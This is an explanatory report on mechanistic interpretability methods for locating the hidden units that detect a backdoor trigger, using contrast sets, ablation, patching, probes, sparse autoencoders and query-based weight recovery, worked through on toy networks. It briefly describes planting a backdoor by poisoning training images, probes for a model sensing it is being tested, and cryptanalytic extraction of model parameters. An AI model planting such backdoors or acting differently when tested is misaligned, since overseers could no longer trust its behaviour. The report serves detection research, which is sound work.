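# Finding the hidden units that detect a condition in a neural network by comparing activations

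## Hidden units, detectors and contrast sets

A neural network computes an output from an input through a long series of simple numerical steps. The numbers that govern those steps come from training rather than from a programmer, so nobody knows in advance which part of a trained network does what. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. One recurring problem is conditional behaviour, where a network acts one way on almost every input and another way when the input meets some condition.

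Suppose an image classifier labels photographs correctly, except that it outputs "aeroplane" for any photograph with a small yellow square in one corner. Some part of the network must respond to the square. We might want to know which of the network's internal numbers change when the square is present, whether those changes produce the wrong label, and whether someone who had never seen the square could work out its colour and position by examining the inside of the network. The obvious approach is to run the classifier on photographs with and without the square and compare its internal numbers. This is easy to do, and most of the difficulty is in working out what one can conclude from the differences.

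### A unit as a template with a threshold

A hidden unit, or neuron, is one number that a network computes between its input and its output. In the simplest case the formula is

a = ReLU(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers arriving at the unit, w is the list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is the bias, a single number. The product w · x is the sum of each number in x times its weight. ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The result, a, is the unit's activation on x.

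Suppose the input is four pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), with w = (1, 1, −1, 0) and b = −1.5. The pixels (1, 1, 0, 0) give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the unit is active. A single bright pixel, (1, 0, 0, 0), gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) also gives −0.5, because the third weight is negative. The fourth pixel has no effect because its weight is zero. The unit is therefore active when the first two pixels are bright and the third is dark, with the weights acting as a template and the bias as a threshold. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes units as firing more the better a stimulus matches the weight template. However, the weighted sum also depends on the size of the inputs. If pixels could take the value 3, the input (3, 0, 0, 0) would activate the unit despite matching the template poorly.

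The activations of one layer of units are the inputs to the next. A unit's outgoing weights determine how much its activation raises or lowers each weighted sum in the next layer. Weights into the first layer apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as a picture, but interpreting weights into later layers requires knowing what the units in the previous layer respond to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) interpreted such weights for curve-detecting units in the image classifier InceptionV1. The weights from an early, cruder curve unit to a later one of the same orientation formed a curve of positive values, while early units of the opposite orientation had negative weights along the same curve. The paper calls a set of features (single units or combinations of units) and the weights between them a *circuit*. In this report, a detector circuit is the set of units and connections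 that recognises a condition and passes the result on to the output.

### The method in five steps

1. Collect a contrast set. It holds flagged inputs, which meet the condition and set off the conditional behaviour, and normal inputs, which do not meet it.
2. Run the network on all of them and record the activation of every hidden unit.
3. Rank the units by how differently they respond to the two groups, for instance by the gap between their average activations.
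4. Intervene on the leading units: change their activations and see whether the behaviour changes.
5. Read what the leading units respond to, from their incoming weights where that is possible.

A detector is any unit, group of units or direction (a weighted combination of units) whose activation separates flagged from normal inputs, whether or not it affects the output. A unit is causal if changing its activation changes the network's behaviour.

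Flaws in the contrast set affect every step after step 1, because the ranking picks up any difference between the two groups. If the photographs with the yellow square also happen to be darker, units that respond to darkness will rank high. To avoid this, paired inputs should differ in only one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Comparing it with an Italian translation picks out the parts of the model that carry the language of the prompt, while comparing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts that deal with the landmark. Neither comparison reveals parts that respond to what the two prompts share, so a component that responds to any factual statement about a place will look irrelevant in the Louvre comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow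 variations for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a hypothesis.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods relying on labelled examples find only the concepts somebody was already looking for. Steps 1 to 3 have this limitation however the inputs are paired, because they require flagged inputs to start with.

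### Three claims about a leading unit

Suppose the ranking puts one unit far ahead of the rest. It is tempting to make three claims about it at once:

- the unit distinguishes flagged from normal inputs;
- the unit causes the conditional behaviour;
- the unit's weights reveal the input that sets the behaviour off.

Recorded activations are enough to show that a unit distinguishes between groups of inputs, provided someone also tests the unit on examples that weren't used to find it. This test is needed because, with thousands of units and a few dozen inputs, some units will separate the groups by chance.

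A difference in a unit's activation does not mean that the unit affects the network's output. A unit could respond perfectly to the yellow square but have outgoing weights of zero, and so have no effect on the label. Conversely, a unit with the same activation on every input comes last in any ranking by difference, yet removing it may destroy the behaviour because later units depend on its constant contribution. Sharkey and colleagues make a related distinction between explaining what activates a component and explaining what happens downstream once it is active, and they would prefer to have both explanations.

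A first-layer unit with a plain template may reveal the yellow square. A unit deep in the network may separate the inputs and cause the wrong label, but its weights apply only to the outputs of hundreds of other units, each of which must also be explained. Even a readable template can leave part of the input undetermined. In the four-pixel example, the weights show what the unit requires, but the fourth pixel could be anything.

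### Ablation, patching, steering and probes

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a baseline value. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and minimum ablation sets it to its lowest value on that dataset. Minimum and zero ablation are the same for a ReLU unit that is inactive on some of the inputs, but they differ for units that are never fully off and for activation functions that can go below zero. If a behaviour disappears after ablation, the network needed the unit's usual activation to produce it, but the result also depends on the baseline. Setting a unit that is normally near 5 to zero may put the network in a state it never otherwise reaches, and that alone may break the output. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, and in most situations prefer activation patching to both.

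Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it took on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting interpretability techniques for non-experts, illustrates it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in one run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in another. In a third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in this context, to produce the other answer.

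With a contrast set, one can patch in either direction. Copying an activation from a flagged run into a normal run tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying from a normal run into a flagged run tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests differ, and use logic gates to show why. For example, a behaviour might require two particular words, with unit A responding to one, unit B to the other, and unit C active only when both A and B are. Copying A's activation into a normal run that has neither word does nothing, because B is still off, but silencing A in a flagged run removes the behaviour. If C instead needs only one of the two, copying A into a normal run produces the behaviour, but silencing A in a flagged run does nothing, because B keeps C active. Someone who patches single units in only one direction could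 therefore miss A and B in one of these circuits.

The either-or pattern also occurs in some language models, where backup components take over when researchers disable the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much patching one site at a time misses. They consider idealised connections in which the effect on the output is a cubic polynomial in the activations at several sites. Patching one site at a time misses 30.0% of the dimensions of that class of mechanisms when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. In the two-site case, the cubic has ten coefficients, and three of them belong to terms containing both variables,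 which no change to a single variable can isolate. The paper's proposed test adds the two interventions that the usual procedure omits. Even then, a causal reading needs further assumptions. *Position* (2026), an essay on causal claims in interpretability, lists three for patching: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the measured quantity reflects the property of interest.

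Steering adds a direction to a network's activations. The researcher replaces h, the list of activations at some point in the network, with h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. If this induces the behaviour, it shows that moving the activations that way is enough to do so, but not that the network ordinarily produces the behaviour by that route. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a steering direction may affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways.

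A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label (here, flagged or normal) from a weighted sum of the activations. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. With 4,000 activations per input and only a few hundred inputs, a linear probe can also usually fit any set of labels on its training examples. Barez and colleagues describe a control for this, which is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one. They use probing to generate hypotheses for causal tests, which is roughly how step 3 of the contrast method should be used too.

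### Why researchers plant backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or built into a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The yellow square is a trigger. Someone could plant the backdoor by pasting the square onto some of the training photographs, changing their labels to "aeroplane", and training the network as usual.

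Attackers plant backdoors in networks, but researchers also plant harmless ones so that they have a known answer to test their methods against. When someone claims to have found what a unit in an ordinary network responds to, there is often nothing to check the claim against. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They suggest testing methods on networks whose workings are known, including ones with weights set by hand or compiled from a simple program.

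Someone who sets a network's weights by hand knows the whole mechanism, while someone who trains a backdoor into it knows the trigger but not which units came to respond to it. A trained backdoor can therefore show whether a method has recovered the trigger, but testing whether a given unit causes the behaviour still requires intervention. It is also unclear how far success with a planted trigger carries over. Sharkey and colleagues worry that work on small, convenient networks will encourage methods that fail in realistic settings, and a yellow square is a very convenient condition to test.

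### What a transformer adds

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the token's starting representation plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

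A standard layer makes two additions. The attention heads come first: each head computes, for every position, how much weight to give to other positions, and copies a transformed version of their contents across. Attention is how information about one word reaches another. Then comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately:

MLP output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream at that position and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each MLP neuron has its incoming weights in a row of W₁ and its outgoing weights in a column of W₂. It is the same kind of unit as in the four-pixel example, except that its template applies to the residual stream instead of pixels. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated version in which a neuron has two templates, and its activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of them passed through a nonlinear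 function.

There is no particular reason to expect an individual number in the residual stream, such as number 17, to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could apply an invertible transformation to the residual stream and undo it in the weights that follow, and the network would behave identically even though every individual number had changed. MLP neurons are better candidates for having a meaning, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. In the residual stream, contrast methods look for directions.

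### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Even where it makes sense to study single units, they often respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units.

For example, suppose two units must represent three features of an image: a wheel, fur and the yellow square. Each feature has a direction 120 degrees from the other two, so a wheel sets the units to (1, 0), the square to (−0.5, 0.87) and fur to (−0.5, −0.87). The units have no ReLU, so they can be negative. To read out a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the units' activations with that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

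| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Wheel readout | Square readout | Fur readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel and square | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square, with unit 2 set to zero | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered exactly, because the false readings it creates for the other two are negative and ReLU removes them. Two features that appear together interfere, and each comes out at half strength. All three together cancel completely. The arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each appears independently in 1% of images, any given pair appears together in one image out of ten thousand.

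Elhage and colleagues observed this effect in small networks of this form that they trained. With five features and two hidden dimensions, a network trained on dense features stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A linear version never stored more features than it had dimensions.

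The bottom row of the table shows a problem for contrast methods. Comparing images that contain only the square with images that contain none of the three features ranks unit 2 first, with a gap of 0.87. But unit 2 doesn't detect only squares, since fur changes its activation by the same amount in the opposite direction. Zeroing it cuts the square readout to a quarter of its strength and creates a false reading of fur. The square corresponds to the direction (−0.5, 0.87), which combines both units. It is still unclear how common such superposition is in large language models. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis there, and note that units can respond to several concepts even when a network has enough units to give each concept its own.

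A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network meant to undo the sharing. Its encoder turns the activations h into a longer list z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in), and its decoder approximates h as a sum of dictionary directions, each scaled by its entry of z. Training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of z, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero. In the toy example, a good SAE would have three entries in z, and the activations (−0.5, 0.87) would activate only the square's entry. The researcher can then run the contrast method on the entries of z, usually called features, instead of on the units.

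SAEs rebuild activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. An SAE's features also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one. An SAE whose training data never contained the trigger may have no feature for it.

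## The method worked by hand on a network of four hidden units

The five steps are easiest to follow on a network small enough to check with pencil and paper. This one takes four numbers, x1 to x4, and has four hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1.5)
- h4 = ReLU(3·x3)

Its output is

y = h1 − h2 + 20·h3 + 0·h4

The network accepts any numbers, but suppose its ordinary inputs consist of zeros and ones. On those inputs, h1 − h2 lies between 0 and 2. If x3 and x4 are both 1, h3 takes the value 0.5 and adds 10 to the output. This increase is the conditional behaviour, and x3 = x4 = 1 is the trigger. h4 responds to x3, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it has no effect on the output.

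The formulas show that h3 is responsible. The exercise is to pretend not to know this and check which steps lead to h3 and which lead elsewhere.

### Activations on eight inputs

The contrast set holds four normal inputs and a copy of each with x3 and x4 set to 1.

| Input | Group | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | normal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | normal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
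| (1, 1, 0, 1) | normal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | flagged | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | flagged | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 11 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | flagged | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 12 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | flagged | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |

### Four ways to rank the units

There are several reasonable ways to measure how differently a unit responds to the two groups, and they disagree about which unit comes first.

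| Unit | Normal mean | Flagged mean | Difference of means | Standardised difference | AUC | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | unbounded | 1 | 10 |
| h4 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.45 | 0.875 | 0 |

The difference of means is the flagged average minus the normal average. It ranks the inert h4 first, at 2.25 against 0.5 for h3, mainly because h4 has a large incoming weight. The scale of a ReLU unit's activation is arbitrary. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of h3 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change the network's output on any input, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). But it raises the difference for h3 to 5 and moves h3 to first place, so the ranking is hard to trust.

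The standardised difference corrects for scale by dividing by the spread within the groups:

|m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the flagged and normal means, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances. For h4, the flagged variance is 0 and the normal variance is 1.6875, which gives a score of 2.45. For h3, both variances are zero, so the formula divides by zero. Software usually avoids this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which gives h3 a very large score.

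AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged input activates the unit more than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting as half. There are 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons. For h3, the flagged input gives the higher activation in all of them, so the AUC is 1. For h4, it gives the higher activation in 12 and ties in 4, because the normal input (0, 1, 1, 0) also gives 3, so the AUC is (12 + 2)/16 = 0.875. An AUC of 0.5 means the unit doesn't help tell the groups apart. A unit that is reliably lower on flagged inputs has an AUC near 0, and separates the groups just as well as one near 1. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned image classifiers, therefore scores units by whichever is larger, AUC or 1 − AUC. In one late layer, the units with the largest effects on a class had an average AUC of 0.351, because many of them lowered the class's score and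 were less active when the class was present.

None of these three statistics uses the outgoing weights. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised neuron rankings for this reason, since the rankings measure the information that a neuron encodes rather than the information that the model uses. The contribution corrects for this by multiplying the difference of means by the outgoing weight, which gives 20 × 0.5 = 10 for h3 and 0 × 2.25 = 0 for h4. In this network the contributions add up to exactly the difference between the average flagged output (10.75) and the average normal output (0.75), so h3 accounts for all of it. The sum is exact only because the hidden units feed straight into the output. With further nonlinear layers in between, the contribution would be an approximation at best.

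AUC correctly ranks h3 above h4 here, but only because of one normal input, (0, 1, 1, 0), which meets half of the condition. Without it, h4 is 0 on every normal input and 3 on every flagged one, so its AUC rises to 1 and ties with h3, and its standardised difference becomes unbounded too.

Similar disagreements occur in trained networks. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a small transformer to sort elliptic curves (equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b) by whether their rank is 0 or 1. The rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions the equation has. Konda scored 512 neurons in the second layer by standardised difference, and a linear probe on the top 20 reached an AUC of 0.992. But the ten neurons with the largest outgoing weights towards the answer were all outside the top 100, and a weighted sum of the first five of these separated the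 two kinds of curve no better than chance. A large outgoing weight does little to separate the groups if the activation it multiplies doesn't differ between them.

Three of Konda's top 20 neurons were more active on rank-1 curves, yet their outgoing weights pushed the answer towards rank 0. None of the 20 was both more active on rank-1 curves and pushed the answer towards rank 1. Together, the 20 neurons contributed 9.71 towards rank 0 on rank-0 curves and only 1.19 on rank-1 curves, so the group distinguished rank 1 by a much weaker push towards rank 0.

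### Ablating the candidates

Setting h3 to zero lowers the flagged outputs from 10, 11, 12 and 10 to 0, 1, 2 and 0, which are the outputs of the matching normal inputs. The normal outputs don't change, because h3 was already zero there. Setting h4 to zero instead changes none of the eight outputs. Patching is consistent with this, since copying h3 = 0.5 from a flagged run into any normal run adds 10 to the output, and copying h4 = 3 adds nothing.

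The choice of baseline matters even in a network this small. Fixing h3 at its mean over all eight inputs, 0.25, gives outputs of 5, 6, 7 and 5 in both groups. This removes the gap between flagged and normal inputs, which correctly identifies h3 as the cause, but it makes every output wrong. Fixing h3 at its mean over the normal inputs alone, which is zero, restores the normal behaviour.

After the ablation, we want to measure the change in the output gap between each flagged input and its normal partner, since almost any working unit affects the output somehow. Zeroing h1 changes the output on six of the eight inputs, but each flagged input still gives exactly 10 more than its normal partner.

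In this network the AUC ranking and the ablation agree. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that rankings of these two kinds usually disagreed in five language models. In their retrieval prompts, they gave the model a record containing a website's domain name and IP address and asked it to copy out one of the two. They first found attention heads that mattered for the task, then ranked the individual numbers in those heads' outputs in two ways. The causal ranking ordered the numbers by how much zeroing each one reduced the probability of the right answer, and the statistical ranking by how much information each one gave about whether the prompt was a retrieval prompt or an ordinary one.

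The two rankings had the same number at the top in one of the five models, different numbers from the same head in three, and numbers from different heads in the remaining one. In Qwen3-8B, the number with the largest causal effect had an AUC of only 0.665, no better than numbers picked at random, although the whole head had an AUC of 1.000. h4 has the opposite problem, since it separates the groups fairly well but has no causal effect. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several numbers may carry overlapping versions of the same signal, but they did not run the joint ablations that could confirm this.

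### Confounded contrast sets

Suppose someone collected the flagged inputs carelessly, so all four are (1, 0, 1, 1). The normal inputs are the same as before. Then h2 is 1 on every flagged input and averages 0.25 on the normal ones, a difference of 0.75. That is more than the 0.5 for the true detector, although h2 doesn't depend on x3 or x4. It responds to x1 being larger than x2, which happens to be true of every flagged input.

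h2 has an AUC of 0.875 here, so h3 still ranks higher. But if (1, 0, 0, 0) is also missing from the normal inputs, h2 separates the groups perfectly, and further analysis of these activations can't rule it out as a detector of the condition. Zeroing h2 on (1, 0, 1, 1) alone doesn't rule it out either, because the output rises from 10 to 11, which shows that h2 has an effect on flagged inputs. Ruling it out requires comparing (1, 0, 0, 0) with (1, 0, 1, 1). With h2 at zero, their outputs are 1 and 11, so the gap between them is still 10.

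Matched pairs avoid this, because each flagged input has a normal partner to compare it with. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, writes the paired difference as

Δ = (1/N) Σ (Zᵢᴬ − Zᵢᴮ)

where Zᵢᴬ and Zᵢᴮ are the measurements for item i under the two conditions and N is the number of items. The study also reports the fraction of pairs in which the difference is positive. In the original contrast set, h1 and h2 have a difference of zero in every single pair, so nothing about x1 or x2 can leak into the ranking. The unit h3 rises by 0.5 in all four pairs, and h4 rises by 3 in three pairs and by nothing in the fourth. The averages are the same as before, but the positive fractions are 1 for h3 and 0.75 for h4.

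Pairing doesn't remove h4, however, because x3 is part of the condition. The near miss (0, 1, 1, 0), in which x3 is 1 and x4 is 0, rules out h4. A good contrast set therefore needs both matched pairs and normal inputs that meet only part of the condition.

Real conditions are harder to isolate than two binary inputs. For example, researchers have trained probes to detect whether a language model represents that it is being tested, typically by comparing benchmark questions with ordinary chat. But benchmark questions also differ from chat in format, with rigid templates and multiple-choice options. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates purpose from format with four groups of prompts: tests in benchmark format, tests in casual format, ordinary requests in casual format, and ordinary requests rewritten to look like a benchmark. A probe that detects testing should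 group these prompts by purpose, whatever their format. The first and third groups alone cannot distinguish it from a probe that detects format, because they differ in both.

The same problem occurred in the experiments by Kadir and colleagues. For each of five models, they trained a detector on the 20 leading heads, and every detector reached an AUC of 1.000 on held-out examples. They then asked "What is the IP address of this website?" without supplying any record. All five detectors flagged every such question, so the detectors were responding at least partly to the wording. After the researchers discarded heads that also responded to networking vocabulary, the false alarms disappeared in the three Qwen models but continued at 100% in the two Gemma models. The AUC on the original kind of data stayed at 1.000 because that data contained no near misses of this type.

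It may be impossible to hold everything else fixed. For example, a language model might prefer larger numbers or numbers whose digits have a larger sum, but these properties usually go together, and changing one often changes the other. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) handles this by building pairs in which one property varies and the rest stay as constant as possible. The earlier analysis, a regression on unpaired data that included all the properties, predicted the results on the pairs well, with a correlation of 0.94 for numbers. So statistical adjustment can sometimes replace pairing, provided that somebody has thought of the confounding property and measured it.

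Even a careful set of pairs can give a direction that depends on how the prompts were worded. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares directions found by subtracting average activations. Directions for the same concept were much less aligned when they came from differently worded prompts than when they came from the same wording on separate halves of the data. Each direction would have looked reliable if tested on held-out items with its own wording.

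### Reading the input from the weights

Suppose the ranking and the ablation have identified h3. We can work out what activates it from its incoming weights, (0, 0, 1, 1), and its bias, −1.5. The inputs x1 and x2 have no effect on it, and it is active whenever x3 + x4 exceeds 1.5.

We can turn this into a concrete input by asking for the smallest change to a normal input x that brings the unit to a chosen activation t, where t is greater than zero. The weighted sum has to rise by t − w·x − b. A change d raises it by w·d, and for a given length of d this product is largest when d points in the same direction as w. The shortest change that works is therefore a multiple of w, and the new input is

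x′ = x + ((t − w·x − b) / |w|²) w

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Start from (1, 0, 0, 0) with t = 0.5, the activation of h3 on flagged inputs. Then w·x = 0 and |w|² = 2, so the multiple is (0.5 − 0 + 1.5)/2 = 1. Adding (0, 0, 1, 1) gives (1, 0, 1, 1), which is exactly the flagged version of the input.

That is partly luck, as the other starting points show.

| Normal input | Result of the formula | Actual flagged copy |
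|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1.5, 0.5) | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

All four results set h3 to 0.5 and add 10 to the output, so they all work as triggers. Two of them differ from the trigger actually used, because the formula spreads the change equally over x3 and x4 even when one of them is already 1. The input (1, 0, 2, 0) also gives h3 = 0.5 and an output of 10, even though x4 = 0, and so does any input with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 + x4 = 2. The weights give the direction in which the unit is sensitive, but many inputs lie equally far along that direction.

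Someone who has never recorded a flagged input also has trouble choosing t. With t = 0.1, the formula changes (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.8, 0.8), and the output rises by only 2. Outside knowledge that every input must be 0 or 1 would solve the problem, because x3 = x4 = 1 is then the only way to exceed 1.5, and the weights completely determine the trigger.

The formula applies directly only to first-layer units, because the best direction for a deeper unit changes between inputs as earlier units switch on and off. Sometimes a single template is still a good approximation. Konda fitted one for a second-layer neuron by regressing its weighted sum (before ReLU) on the network's inputs. For the top-ranked neuron, the fitted template explained 89% of the variation in that sum. Its coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.997 with those of the Mestre–Nagao sum, which mathematicians already used to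 estimate the rank of a curve. Konda could therefore compare the template with a known formula, much as researchers can compare one with a planted trigger.

### Finding the boundary without the weights

The template of h3 can be recovered without looking inside the network. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (Baum and Lang, 1990) describes the basic idea for networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. The search starts with two inputs that the network classifies differently. At least one hidden unit must switch somewhere on the straight line between them. Querying the network at the midpoint shows which half of the line still has ends with different outputs, and the search repeats on that half. Each query halves the length of the segment known to contain a switch.

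In the example, the input moves in a straight line from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1, 1). A fraction s of the way along, the input is (1, 0, s, s), and h3 switches on when 2s = 1.5, at s = 0.75. The output is 0 up to that point and 40s − 30 afterwards. A search for where the output leaves zero would find an output of 0 at s = 0.5 and 5 at s = 0.875, then narrow the interval towards 0.75. This locates one point on the boundary of h3, (1, 0, 0.75, 0.75).

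The boundary is the set of inputs where the weighted sum plus the bias is exactly zero, here x3 + x4 = 1.5. In two dimensions such a set is a line, in three a plane, and in general a hyperplane. With n inputs it takes n suitably placed points to fix one. Baum and Lang found the extra points by making small steps away from the first and searching for the boundary again. In the example, the other three matched pairs happen to supply them:

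- (0, 1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 1) crosses at (0, 1, 1, 0.5);
- (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1, 1) crosses at (1, 1, 0.5, 1);
- (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1) crosses at (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75).

The next step is to find weights w and a bias b that satisfy w·x + b = 0 at all four points. The first and last points differ only in x1, so w1 must be zero. The remaining equations then give w2 = 0, w3 = w4 and b = −1.5w3. The solution is therefore (0, 0, c, c) with bias −1.5c for any nonzero c, which is h3's template with an unknown multiplier.

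The method's weakness is that it finds only boundaries that lie between available inputs. Baum and Lang tested it on random networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, and it found at least 197 of the units in each of five trials. It did much worse on a network that computes whether the number of ones among 200 bits is odd or even, where each hidden unit has its own threshold, at ½, 1½, 2½ and so on. The search recovered only 46 of the 200 units from 30,000 pairs of random inputs, yet the reconstructed network was right 99.7% of the time. Random strings of 200 bits nearly always contain about 100 ones, so the missing units, which had very high or very low thresholds, rarely mattered.

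This is a problem for finding a hidden trigger, because the unit that detects it hardly ever matters on ordinary inputs. All four normal inputs in the example have x3 + x4 of at most 1, and so does every point on a straight line between any two of them. A search between normal inputs would therefore never reach x3 + x4 = 1.5, however many queries it used. The resulting reconstruction would be perfect on normal inputs but would omit h3.

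### Sign, scale and later work on recovering parameters

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) adapted the line search to ReLU networks of any depth. The output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate along a line until some unit switches, so they looked for places where the slope changes. They also searched along long, randomly placed lines far from the centre of the input space, instead of between examples. A long enough line crosses any given first-layer boundary, including that of h3, but all the other units cause slope changes along it too. First-layer boundaries are straight, while those of deeper units bend where they meet the boundaries of earlier units. The weights between layers can be calculated from how they bend.

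A slope change also gives the template more directly. At (1, 0, 0.75, 0.75), the output's rates of change with respect to the four inputs are (0, 2, 0, 0) on the side where h3 is inactive and (0, 2, 20, 20) on the side where it is active. The difference, (0, 0, 20, 20), is h3's incoming weights times its outgoing weight. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used such differences to copy a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters. The extraction took roughly three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The method needs precise numerical outputs, which deployed systems rarely provide.

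Querying a network cannot recover all of its properties, however many queries are made. The (0, 0, 20, 20) in the example could come from weights of 1 and an outgoing weight of 20 or from weights of 10 and an outgoing weight of 2, and queries cannot distinguish these two networks because they compute the same function. Queries also cannot recover the order of the units within a layer or detect h4, whose outgoing weight is zero. Recording activations would reveal h4, but comparing them would rank it first even though it has no effect on the output.

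The unknown scale doesn't matter for reading a template, because (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 10, 10) describe the same pattern. An unknown sign matters more. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Scalar Probes* that reversing the signs of a unit's weights and bias leaves its boundary in place but swaps the active and inactive sides. With the wrong sign, the template for h3 would read "x3 and x4 both low", the opposite of the trigger.

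One might expect the output to settle the sign, but other units can compensate. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, identify the symmetry responsible, which for ReLU comes from the identity ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. In the example we could replace 20·h3 with

20·ReLU(x3 + x4) + 20·ReLU(1.5 − x3 − x4) − 30

This equals 0 when x3 + x4 is 0 or 1, and 10 when it is 2, so the behaviour is identical on all eight inputs and on every other input without negative numbers. But the mechanism is different. The first new unit is active on any input with x3 or x4 present, and contributes 30 to the gap between the groups. The second is active only on normal inputs, contributes −20, and has an AUC of 0. Zeroing the first changes outputs in both groups, while zeroing the second changes only the normal outputs. Comparing activations here would give a different account of the same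 backdoor, and that account would be correct for this network.

Martinelli and colleagues show that if the activation function has no symmetry, the outputs determine each unit's incoming weights completely. For functions such as tanh, where flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, the outputs determine the weights up to sign, and for ReLU the scale is unknown as well. To recover the weights, Martinelli and colleagues train several oversized networks to imitate the target and keep the weight vectors that recur across them. They recovered networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 units trained on small images, usually with some surplus units, and say that the computation required currently limits the method to small networks.

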